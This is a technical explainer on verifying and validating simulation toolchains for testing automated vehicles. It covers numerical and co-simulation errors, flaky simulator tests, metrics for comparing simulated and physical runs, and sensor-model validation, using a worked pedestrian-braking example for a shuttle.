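Correct code still gives approximate results, and the size of the error depends on settings that the user chooses. Whoever builds the toolchain is therefore responsible for solution verification. The basic method is to change one setting at a time and rerun the simulation until the quantity of interest stops changing noticeably.

Engineers can also estimate the remaining error from the time step without knowing the true answer. Reducing the step from 50 ms to 25 ms lowers the braking distance by 0.10 m, to 8.10 m. With a first-order method, the error left in the finer run is about as large as that change, so the best estimate is 8.10 − 0.10 = 8.00 m. This technique, called Richardson extrapolation, works only if the steps are already small enough for the error to shrink at the expected rate.

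Some solvers adjust their time steps automatically to keep an estimated error below a set tolerance. A user can tighten the tolerance tenfold and check whether the gap changes. The sampling interval, the time between recorded results, needs a similar check. At 8 m/s, a shuttle logged every 0.1 s travels 0.8 m between entries. This doesn't affect the gap once the shuttle has stopped, but the log could miss the closest approach to a pedestrian the shuttle drives past.

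Oberkampf and colleagues also treat checking for human mistakes in preparing inputs and reading outputs as part of solution verification. For example, somebody might load the file for an empty shuttle into a full-load run. Changing the time step would not reveal this mistake, so a second person has to check the inputs.

The European guidance calls for an upper bound on each numerical error. The shuttle's developer can remove the 0.20 m error above by using the average speed over each step, which is exact for constant deceleration. The connections between programs are harder to deal with.

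### Coupled simulators and timing

A driving toolchain often combines separate programs for the vehicle, the sensors and the traffic. In such a co-simulation, each program solves its own equations independently and exchanges data with the others only at set times. *Integrating AADL and FMI to Extend Virtual Integration Capability* (2018) describes how this works in the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for connecting simulation tools. A master algorithm controls the exchanges, and between exchanges each program uses old or extrapolated inputs.

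If the shuttle's software issues a brake command just after an exchange, the vehicle model does not receive it until the next exchange. At 8 m/s with a 50 ms exchange step, the shuttle can travel up to 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 m further before braking, a fifth of the 2.0 m gap. A 10 ms step reduces this to 0.08 m, or 4% of the gap. The developer chooses 10 ms and includes 0.08 m in the total uncertainty as a numerical allowance. This assumes that only one exchange can delay braking. If the camera image also has to wait for an exchange, the allowance doubles.

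Coupling errors normally shrink as the exchange step gets shorter, but shorter steps require more computing. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) gives rules of thumb for choosing the step from the highest frequency at which the components change. However, *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (2025) shows that changing the step during a run can increase the mismatch between coupled programs, even when the new step is smaller. It is safer to keep the step fixed within each run and compare runs with different steps.

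Computing time can cause larger errors. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the driving software before moving on, so the software's computing takes no simulated time unless the developer adds a delay. If the shuttle's whole 0.5 s delay were computing time, leaving it out would increase the simulated gap from 2.0 m to 6.0 m. In asynchronous mode, the simulator does not wait, and the result depends on the speed of the computer. If one simulated second takes ten real seconds to run, 0.5 s of computing takes only 0.05 s of simulated time, and the gap is 5.6 m. The developer can avoid both errors by measuring the delay on the shuttle's own computer and inserting it in simulated time.

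### Game engines and graphics processors

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose makers prioritize smooth graphics over repeatable physics. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, explain that an engine often uses the duration of the last frame as its next physics step. The steps therefore get longer when the computer is busy, and as the braking table shows, step length can change the stopping distance. Users should therefore set a fixed physics step.

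An engine may also draw a frame between two physics updates. The camera image then lags behind the physics or shows an extrapolated position, which can affect tests of perception.

Graphics processors do many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary. Because computers round their numbers, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so a change in order can change the result. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding alone does not cause differences between runs, although people often blame it, because the same operations in the same order on the same machine give the same rounding error every time.

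### How often identical tests give different results

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They scripted six encounters between cars and pedestrians at a junction, with no driving software involved, and ran each 1,000 times at various computer loads. They used synchronous mode and a fixed 50 ms step. The standard deviation of a road user's position reached 59 cm in the worst case, after a car hit a pedestrian. The position of a second car, not involved in the collision, also began to vary about five seconds later. When the team ignored everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at 75% or below, the deviation stayed under 1 cm.

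A position can vary without changing the outcome of a test. Testers call a test flaky if identical runs give different outcomes, and two later studies ran every test ten times to count the flaky ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) counted how often the pass or fail verdict changed for each safety requirement. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) used a stricter definition, counting a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed.

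| Study | Simulator | Driving system and setting | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA | Built-in autopilot, town | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA | Several networks plus a conventional controller, town | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA | Single network, town | 100 | 0–40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, town | 1,000 | 22–74% |
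| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, empty one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA | Single network, hazardous events | 220 | 44% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive | Small built-in network, generated roads | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The ranges cover different safety requirements. The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and autopilot, yet the rate of flakiness is 1% on an empty road and up to 74% in a town with traffic. The rate therefore depends on the scenario, and a developer has to measure it on its own scenarios. Chance and colleagues, who used CARLA 0.9.6, warn that results can also change with the version of CARLA and its game engine. Osikowicz and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.15.

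Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky CARLA tests. In 28, every run looked like normal driving, but the car might hit another vehicle in one run and miss it in the next. Only one test showed physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared. Discarding flaky tests could therefore remove real failures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests it found to be flaky.

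The causes are only partly known. Amini and colleagues suspect inconsistent timing between the simulator and the driving software, as well as random noise that both simulators add to camera images. Osikowicz and colleagues found that two runs of the same scenario first differed within the first three observations in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, which suggests that the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scene. They also mention a known fault in CARLA's collision detection, which better code verification might have caught and which may explain why collision counts varied so much.

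### Seeds, repeated runs and version control

A simulator may deliberately vary a pedestrian's walking speed at random because real pedestrians differ. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Engineers reuse the same seed to reproduce a failure and change it to sample other walking speeds.

However, a seed does not control the order in which parallel calculations finish. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could and used synchronous mode, and still got the rates in the table. A simulator's seed does not necessarily control the driving system either. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) covers systems that use generative models and may choose different actions when given the same instruction and starting conditions. If the real vehicle would vary in the same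 way, the variation is not a fault in the toolchain.

Testers need repeated runs to measure the remaining variation. As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main tests, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs will reveal frequent flakiness but not rare events. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 cm. At that rate, ten runs would miss these deviations 97% of the time, and 100 runs would miss them 74% of the time. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend adding runs until the largest deviation stabilizes, and using that deviation rather than the average to judge the variation.

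To save computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. At least 89% of the tests the classifiers flagged were flaky, and they caught at least 76% of all flaky tests. A developer would need to train its own classifiers, because these may not be accurate for another simulator or driving system.

Version control means keeping a record of which code, models, maps and settings produced each result. The record cannot make a run repeatable, but it helps engineers separate the effect of a change from chance. If the shuttle fails a test after a software update, they can run the old and new versions many times each and compare the failure rates. The record should include the simulator version, the seed, the hardware, the computer's load and what was in the scene. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting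 Variables* (2025), CARLA does not log how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually places, so two supposedly identical tests may contain different traffic.

### Why verification comes before validation

Numerical and modelling errors can cancel out. Suppose the real shuttle brakes at only 3.8 m/s² and its true gap is 1.58 m. The model assumes 4 m/s², which should give a gap of 2.0 m, but a 50 ms exchange step delays braking and reduces the gap by 0.4 m. The simulated gap is then 1.6 m, and the developer sees agreement to within 2 cm.

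The agreement would not hold at other speeds, because the error from the delay grows in proportion to speed and the error from the brakes grows with the square of speed. At 12 m/s, the real shuttle would need about 0.35 m more to stop than the simulation predicts. Calibration would not help, because the developer would be adjusting the brake model to compensate for a numerical error.

If the developer first shortens the exchange step to 10 ms, the simulated gap is at least 1.92 m, which is at least 0.34 m larger than the measured gap. The exchange delay now shrinks the simulated gap by no more than 0.08 m, so it cannot explain why that gap is too large. The developer therefore knows to look for the fault in the brake model.

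## Comparing simulated runs with physical tests

Once verification has limited the numerical errors, any difference between a simulated gap and a measured one that is larger than those errors comes from the models or from the physical test. Validation measures that difference. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) cite a definition under which a model is valid only for a stated domain, range of accuracy and application. The developer should define all three before arranging the physical tests.

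### Setting up the comparison

The developer first chooses the referent. For the claim that the shuttle stops short of a pedestrian 14 m ahead, the obvious choice is a set of track runs in which the real shuttle brakes for a dummy. Recorded camera data would be cheaper and might be enough to check a camera model, but they allow only open-loop tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found 55 that used a referent with real surroundings, sensing and control. Of those 55, 50 included experiments with a physical vehicle or hardware.

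Ciuffo and colleagues say that the scenarios used for validation should differ from those used for calibration. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. It compares a small self-driving car with its simulated copy. The simulated turning radius was 0.16 m too small in right turns and 0.81 m too small in left turns, and the left-turn error was almost half the real radius. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that whoever calibrated the model used right turns.

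The shuttle's developer could calibrate the brake model on runs from 5 m/s and keep the runs from 8 m/s for validation. If the model fails validation and the developer adjusts it to fit the 8 m/s runs, those runs become calibration data and the developer needs new ones to validate the model.

Testers also need to measure the conditions of each track run, because they never quite match the plan. A shuttle that arrives at 8.2 m/s instead of 8.0 m/s stops with 0.5 m less to spare. If nobody records the actual speed, the developer may blame the brake model for the difference. Testers need to check their instruments too. The small-car team measured a known distance of 240 mm with its tracking cameras and found an average error of 0.4 mm.

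The developer can then rerun the simulation with the recorded conditions. Fremont and colleagues did this for four of their track runs, simulating each one five times. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines position errors in metres with timing errors in seconds. The repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4, so errors in triggering the dummy cannot explain the whole mismatch.

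When simulated and physical conditions cannot match, engineers have to correct for the difference. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the real vehicle reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. A vehicle rotates faster when it takes the same curve at higher speed, so the rates of rotation could be compared only after dividing them by speed. The comparison also exposed a fault in the simulator that neither data set revealed on its own. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were physically incompatible, because a real vehicle leans more when it corners harder.

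Simulated and physical tests both need to be repeated. In one of Fremont and colleagues' test cases, the simulated car came within 4.8 m of the pedestrian, while five track runs gave distances from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. With only one track run, the team could have judged the simulator fairly accurate or badly wrong, depending on the run. Repeating a deterministic simulation with identical inputs adds no information, so Mertens and Denil describe drawing new values for uncertain inputs, such as a starting position known only to within the measuring device's error.

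Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating the submodels separately as well as the whole toolchain. For the shuttle's brake model, that might mean track runs with several levels of braking and runs in which the vehicle simply coasts. They suggest approaching the full toolchain in three steps:

1. Move the simulated vehicle along the path recorded on the track and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data.
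2. Follow the same path again, but compare what the perception software detects.
3. Let the driving software control the vehicle and compare the outcome.

If only the third comparison fails, the fault is probably in the vehicle model, the timing or the interaction between components. Testing only the whole toolchain could miss two errors that cancel out, while testing only the submodels could miss errors that arise when they interact.

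Finally, the developer chooses a metric and sets a tolerance before seeing the results. The metric has to be chosen in advance because different metrics can give opposite impressions of the same data. The tolerance should follow from the decision. An error of 0.5 m does not change the verdict when the simulated gap is 2.0 m, but it could when the gap is 0.3 m. Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026), in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, compared driver-assistance tests in a simulator and on a proving ground, using measures such as brake response time and the distance between vehicles. They found close agreement in some scenarios and propose combining thresholds with a classification of scenarios.

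### Comparing two signals

With one simulated run and one real run, engineers can compare signals such as speed or deceleration over time. Let sᵢ and rᵢ be the simulated and real values at sample i, out of N samples. The European guidance includes these metrics:

- Peak error = 100% × |max r − max s| / max r. It compares only the highest values and ignores when they occur.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) = √[Σ(sᵢ − rᵢ)² / N]. It has the same unit as the signal, but it hides whether the simulated values are too high or too low. It also shrinks if the recording includes a long stretch in which the signals agree because nothing happens.
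- Sprague-Geers magnitude error M = √(Σsᵢ² / Σrᵢ²) − 1, and phase error P = (1/π) arccos[Σsᵢrᵢ / √(Σsᵢ² · Σrᵢ²)]. M shows whether the simulated signal is too strong or too weak overall, although excesses at one time can offset shortfalls at another. P measures differences in timing and shape. The combined error √(M² + P²) no longer shows the sign of M.
- Correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²], where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. It equals 1 whenever one signal rises and falls in exact proportion to the other, even if it is twice as large. The guidance takes the absolute value, so a simulated signal that falls whenever the real one rises could also score 1.

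Two invented faults show how these metrics can mislead. In the first, the simulated shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² but the real one manages only 3.6 m/s². In the second, both brake at 4 m/s², but the real brakes act 0.1 s later. The metrics compare the deceleration during the first 2.5 s after detection:

| Metric | Simulated brakes too strong | Simulated brakes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Excess in the simulated gap | 0.89 m | 0.80 m |
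| Peak error | 11% | 0% |
| RMSE | 0.36 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
| Sprague-Geers magnitude error | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Sprague-Geers phase error | 0 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The two faults exaggerate the gap by similar amounts. Peak error does not detect the second fault at all and correlation does not detect the first, while RMSE is more than twice as large for the slightly less harmful fault. It is therefore best to compare the quantity of interest first and then use the signals to find the cause of a mismatch. The two Sprague-Geers components help with this because they distinguish a brake that is too strong from one that acts at the wrong time.

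Engineers also have to align the signals in time. One method in the guidance matches the moments when the two signals first reach a set level. Using this method on deceleration would shift the late braking by 0.1 s and remove the second fault from every metric, although the gap would still be wrong by 0.8 m. Aligning the signals at the moment the pedestrian steps out avoids this problem.

Mertens and Denil warn that relative errors can mislead when the reference value is close to zero. If the simulation predicts a gap of 10 cm and the shuttle stops 5 cm from the dummy, the error is only 5 cm but 100% of the measured gap. An absolute tolerance in metres makes more sense for the shuttle.

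Sensor data such as images and laser reflections need metrics of their own, which the next section covers.

### Comparing repeated runs

Repeated runs allow the developer to compare the whole spread of results. Suppose the developer simulates the shuttle's braking five times, with small variations in speed and grip, and runs the real test five times on the track. These invented gaps are in order of size:

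| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated gap (m) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Measured gap (m) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Difference (m) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For each set, the cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of runs with a gap of x or less. Plotted as a curve, it climbs in steps from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical distance between the two curves:

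D = max |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)|.

Here D is 0.4, because between 1.9 m and 2.0 m the measured curve has reached four fifths and the simulated curve only two fifths. D has no unit and is a poor measure of the size of an error. If every simulated gap were larger than every measured one, D would be 1 whether the sets were 1 cm or 10 m apart.

The area validation metric adds up the whole area between the curves:

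A = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx.

With equal numbers of runs, this is the average difference between the gaps once both sets are in order of size. For the shuttle,

A = (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.30 m.

The result is in metres, so the developer can compare it directly with the tolerance. But the formula ignores direction and would also give 0.30 m if the simulation were too pessimistic by the same amounts, so the developer has to report which side the area lies on. Here the measured gap is smaller than the simulated gap at every position in the table, so the whole 0.30 m is on the unsafe side.

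The area metric also does not account for chance. If a perfect simulator and the real shuttle both produced gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.5 m, the area between two sets of five runs would still average roughly 0.35 m. The 0.30 m therefore does not prove that the simulator is too optimistic, nor does it show that the simulator is accurate. Until there are more runs, it is safer to treat the 0.30 m as a real error.

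### Why failing to find a difference is not validation

A two-sample t-test compares the difference between two means with the scatter in the data. The variances of the simulated and measured gaps are 0.245 m² and 0.315 m², so

t = (2.0 − 1.7) / √[(0.245 + 0.315) / 5] ≈ 0.90.

At the usual 5% significance level, the test rejects the hypothesis that the means are equal only if t exceeds 2.31. Here it does not, and a developer might be tempted to report that the simulator has passed.

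The European guidance starts from the hypothesis that the model is accurate and tests whether the data contradict it. Because weak data are less likely to reveal an inaccurate model, a developer could make a poor simulator more likely to pass by doing fewer track runs or by measuring the gap between simulated and physical results less precisely.

With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the means extends from −0.47 m to 1.07 m. The simulator could therefore understate the gap slightly or overstate it by more than a metre. If the developer had set a tolerance of 0.5 m in advance, these runs would not have shown that the simulator was within it.

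The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is even weaker here, because with five runs in each set it can detect a difference at the 5% level only if the two sets do not overlap at all. If the real difference in means were 0.3 m, a t-test would need about 50 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Simulated runs are inexpensive, so the developer could do thousands of them and would then need only about half as many track runs.

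Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the t-test would probably reject a simulator that was wrong by only 2 cm, which hardly matters for this decision. Checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance is more useful. The developer then has to demonstrate accuracy, and more track runs make it easier for a good simulator to pass.

### Checking whether the verdicts agree

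Mertens and Denil also describe a valid model as one that leads people to much the same decisions as experiments on the real system would. In a safety test, the decision is often whether the system passes or fails. Simulated and physical signals can differ without changing that result, but a tiny difference can change it when the shuttle stops very close to the pedestrian.

When a simulated run and a physical test are each judged pass or fail, there are four possible outcomes: both pass, both fail, only the simulation fails (a false alarm), or only the physical test fails (a missed failure). Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report all four and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. Of the 235 studies they mapped, only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates, while 107 compared sensor data or perception. *SimVerity* (2026) measures how often AI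 agents that succeed in simulation fail in physical deployment.

In an early example, the 2020 experiment at Concord, 14 of 15 track runs of cases that the car had passed in simulation were safe. Ten of the runs tested cases that Fremont and colleagues had picked because they were close to simulated failures, and the one unsafe run was among these. In 11 of the 15 runs, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian differed from the simulated value by more than 2 m. Most of the safe results matched the simulation because the car had plenty of room, so they are weak evidence that the simulator would be right when the car has less room.

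Results also varied between track runs of the same case. One case that failed in simulation was unsafe in two track runs and safe in the other two. For such a case, comparing failure rates makes more sense than comparing single verdicts.

A newer experiment used a small ground robot that a neural network steers around a track. For *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), researchers searched for small changes to the camera image that would make the robot leave the track. They tried 60 of these changes on the real robot and twice each in simulation, and compared each simulated run with the physical result:

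| Outcome | Concord, 23 track runs | Ground robot, 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in both | 5 | 58 |
| False alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Missed failure | 1 | 28 |
| Pass in both | 14 | 31 |
| Overall agreement | 83% | 74% |
| Simulated failures that were real | 63% | 95% |
| Simulated passes that failed in reality | 7% | 47% |

The overall agreement is similar, but the errors are very different. The robot's simulator almost never raised a false alarm, so it was a good way to choose what to test on the hardware. But a simulated pass was very weak evidence of a real one, because nearly half of the tests that passed in simulation failed in reality.

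The robot figures should be treated with some caution, partly because the 120 comparisons involve only 60 physical results, each counted twice. The simulated track was also a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Some of the missed failures may therefore come from the difference in tracks rather than from the simulator. The researchers wanted to test their method on a different layout, but validating the simulator would have required matching tracks.

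The small-car experiment did use matching tracks, and it shows which part of a simulation causes the verdicts to differ. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested two driving systems. One was a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, and the other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. Each drove around obstacles in reality, in a software-only simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data (vehicle-in-the-loop), and in mixed reality, where the team inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs:

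| System and course | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
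| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Every method gave the right answer on the easy course, so a team that validated its simulator only there would have found perfect agreement with the physical tests. On the hard course, the single network failed in every software-only simulation run but never in reality. In the new room, the simulation made the opposite error and missed every failure. Using a real car with simulated images did not correct the false alarms on the hard course, which suggests that the images caused them, not the car's motion.

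To confirm the cause for the modular system, the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so perception had caused its four earlier failures. The average distance between the real and simulated paths, using a measure based on their widest separation, also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row. The match at four out of eight is partly luck, since a system that fails half the time fails exactly four times in only 27% of sets of eight runs. The experiment used a scale-model car indoors, so the results may not carry over to a full-size shuttle in daylight.

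### Comparing simulators with each other

Physical tests are expensive, so researchers also compare simple simulators with more detailed ones. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, including one in which a car brakes for a crossing pedestrian. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles and simplified the vehicle's motion. The two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

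Those percentages make the simple simulators look more reliable than they are, because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The team also searched for failures when a slower vehicle cuts in front of the car. Six searches in the simple simulator, with about 600 tests each, found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches of the same length in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

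The team then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree. Their method uses the simple simulator where the classifier predicts agreement and the detailed one elsewhere. It found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, but it also missed some. When the team took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian tests failed, as did 16% of the lane-change tests for the second driving system.

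In their earlier study of three simulators, Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. This rule can discard a real failure that only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce. Neither that study nor the newer experiments used a physical car. A developer who screens scenarios with a fast simulator should therefore rerun a random sample of the passing scenarios in a detailed simulator, and repeat some of those on a test track.

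## Checking simulated sensors, traffic and learned simulators

Developers need only a tape measure to check the gap that the real shuttle leaves. The simulated gap depends on d, the distance at which the shuttle detects the pedestrian, which in turn depends on how well the toolchain imitates the sensors. The simulated gap also depends on what the simulated pedestrian and traffic do. A camera produces millions of numbers a second and no two pedestrians behave alike, so developers need other ways to compare the simulated sensors, pedestrians and traffic with real ones.

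### How sensor models work

The simplest sensor model, called a low-fidelity or ideal model, reports every object in the sensor's field of view at its true position. A medium-fidelity model, which *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls "phenomenological", imitates a sensor's typical errors without simulating their causes. Both work mainly from a list of objects. A high-fidelity model simulates the physics of the sensor in a three-dimensional scene, which takes more computation (*EDGAR*, 2023).

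With a low-fidelity camera, the shuttle always detects the pedestrian at 14 m. A medium-fidelity camera might miss the pedestrian in one image out of ten. If that camera takes ten images a second and misses the pedestrian in the first one, the shuttle travels another 0.8 m before the next image, and the gap shrinks from 2.0 m to 1.2 m.

High-fidelity models differ more between sensors. Camera models draw an image of the scene. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) contrasts fast simulators, which assume a perfect pinhole camera, with slower ones that trace rays of light between surfaces. Lidar models trace laser rays to the surfaces they hit. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023) reports that the geometry is fairly well understood, but that it is hard to predict how bright each reflection will be and which rays will not return. A pedestrian in a dark coat can therefore be visible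 to the lidar at 14 m in the simulation but not on the street. Radar is even harder to model, because radio waves can bounce off several surfaces and produce ghost objects.

Widely used simulators leave out many such faults. *VisionSIM* (2026) points out that a real lidar aimed at a highly reflective object may report a phantom obstacle in front of it. If the toolchain lacks this effect, the developer will not find out that the shuttle brakes unnecessarily in front of a road sign.

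The fidelity labels describe how a model works and do not guarantee accuracy. BSI's *BS ISO 11010-2 Passenger cars* (2026) is a draft international standard for classifying sensor models. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) covers what a developer should document to show that a sensor model is credible within a particular simulator, but neither document replaces a comparison with real measurements.

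### Comparing raw data and comparing detections

Explicit validation compares the simulated sensor data directly with real data. Often this just means looking at both. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that nearly all the models it covered came with pictures of their output for visual comparison. For lidar and radar, engineers can measure the average distance from each real point to the nearest simulated one. With M real points xₘ and simulated points yₙ, this is

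D = (1/M) Σₘ minₙ ‖xₘ − yₙ‖.

The direction in which the distance is measured matters. Suppose the real lidar returns two points from the pedestrian at 14 m, and the simulated lidar returns the same two plus a ghost point at 5 m. Every real point has an exact match in the simulated data, so D is 0. Measured from the simulated points to the real ones, the average distance is (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3 m. Engineers should therefore calculate the average in both directions and report the larger.

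Implicit validation feeds real and simulated data to the same perception software and compares what it detects. One metric is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the two detected outlines divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The shuttle's developer can also compare detection distances. If the software detects the dummy at 14.0 m in simulation but at 13.2 m on the track, the real gap between the shuttle and the dummy will be 0.8 m smaller.

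The two approaches can rank the same models in opposite orders. Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar and reproduced the drive with three radar models:

| Radar model | Distance between points (lower is better) | IoU (higher is better) | Tracking error (lower is better) |
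|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.381 | 0.545 | 0.342 |
| Learned from measurements | 0.051 | 0.347 | 0.314 |
| Ray tracing | 0.152 | 0.346 | 0.304 |

The ideal model produced the least realistic points but the most realistic outlines. It spread its points evenly around the car, so the tracking software could easily estimate the car's position, as it could with the real data. The ray-tracing model put too many points on the visible edge, which shifted the estimated track. However, the ideal model came last again on the tracking error, which combines errors in position and in the number of objects, so the best model depends on the metric even within implicit validation.

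Ngo and colleagues average several such metrics into one overall gap. By that measure, ray tracing did best in almost all their scenarios but relatively badly when several vehicles crossed in front of the radar. A developer interested in crossing pedestrians would want to see the result for that scenario separately.

*A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) describes direct comparison as necessary but not sufficient. Explicit validation helps engineers find what is wrong with a sensor model, and its results stay valid when the perception software changes. Implicit validation shows whether the fault matters, but only for the software they tested, because a retrained network may react to a difference that the old version ignored.

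Averages can also hide disagreement about individual objects. Suppose the software detects only the first of two pedestrians in the real images and only the second in the simulated ones. It finds half the pedestrians in both cases, but the results differ for each pedestrian. Chen and Negrut avoid this problem by pairing each real object with its simulated counterpart before comparing results (*Instance Performance Difference*, 2024). They demonstrated the method on rocks in images of lunar terrain.

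### Realistic images and realistic detections

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking images lead to more realistic perception. They trained ten image generators to redraw virtual copies of real streets and ran three perception networks on 96 pairs of real and generated images.

The baseline generator reproduced its target images best, with a structural similarity of 0.59, where 1 is identical. But the road area that one network found in those images overlapped poorly with the area it found in the real ones, with an IoU of only 0.38. Another generator visibly failed, with a similarity of 0.25, yet its IoU was 0.58. A developer who cared only about finding the road would have chosen the generator with the worse images. For steering, the baseline did better, with an agreement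 score of 0.36 compared with 0.25 for the failed generator.

The experiment's similarity score compares each generated image with a virtual target, not with the real photograph, so it does not directly measure photographic realism. The pairs also come from only three streets.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), by contrast, found a clear correlation between four common image-quality scores and how well detections in real and rendered images agreed. Both findings could be right, because image scores may be a useful warning when one rendering method starts to produce blurred or distorted images, but a poor way to choose between methods that make different kinds of error.

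Human judgement is no more reliable. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people strongly preferred one method of adding fog to images, but training detectors on images made with that method did not significantly improve detection performance. The study concerned training data, so it is only indirect evidence about test images.

Matching detections can mislead if they match for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that steers left because of a pedestrian in a real image but because of a road sign in the synthetic version. To detect this, the method searches for the smallest change to each image that would alter the output, then compares where those changes fall. In the 2026 work, on two further streets, this comparison was almost uncorrelated with whether the outputs agreed (−0.07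 to −0.02 for the three networks). The method is better for finding suspicious cases than for ranking simulators, because different ways of locating the decisive pixels did not always agree.

### Simulated road users

The easiest way to obtain realistic traffic is to replay a recording, so that every car and pedestrian repeats its original movements. This works in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the vehicle under test may do something that the recorded vehicle did not, and the replayed cars and pedestrians will not react to it.

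Suppose a car followed the recording vehicle at 8 m/s, 10 m behind it, and the recording vehicle never braked. The developer replaces the recording vehicle with the simulated shuttle and adds a pedestrian. The shuttle brakes for the pedestrian, and 2.25 s later the replayed car hits it from behind, still at 8 m/s. A driver who reacted after 1 s and braked at 4 m/s² would have stopped 2 m behind the shuttle, so the collision is a false alarm. Replay can also hide failures. If a recorded pedestrian saw a car coming and stepped back onto the kerb, the replayed pedestrian will always step back, even if the shuttle never detects them.

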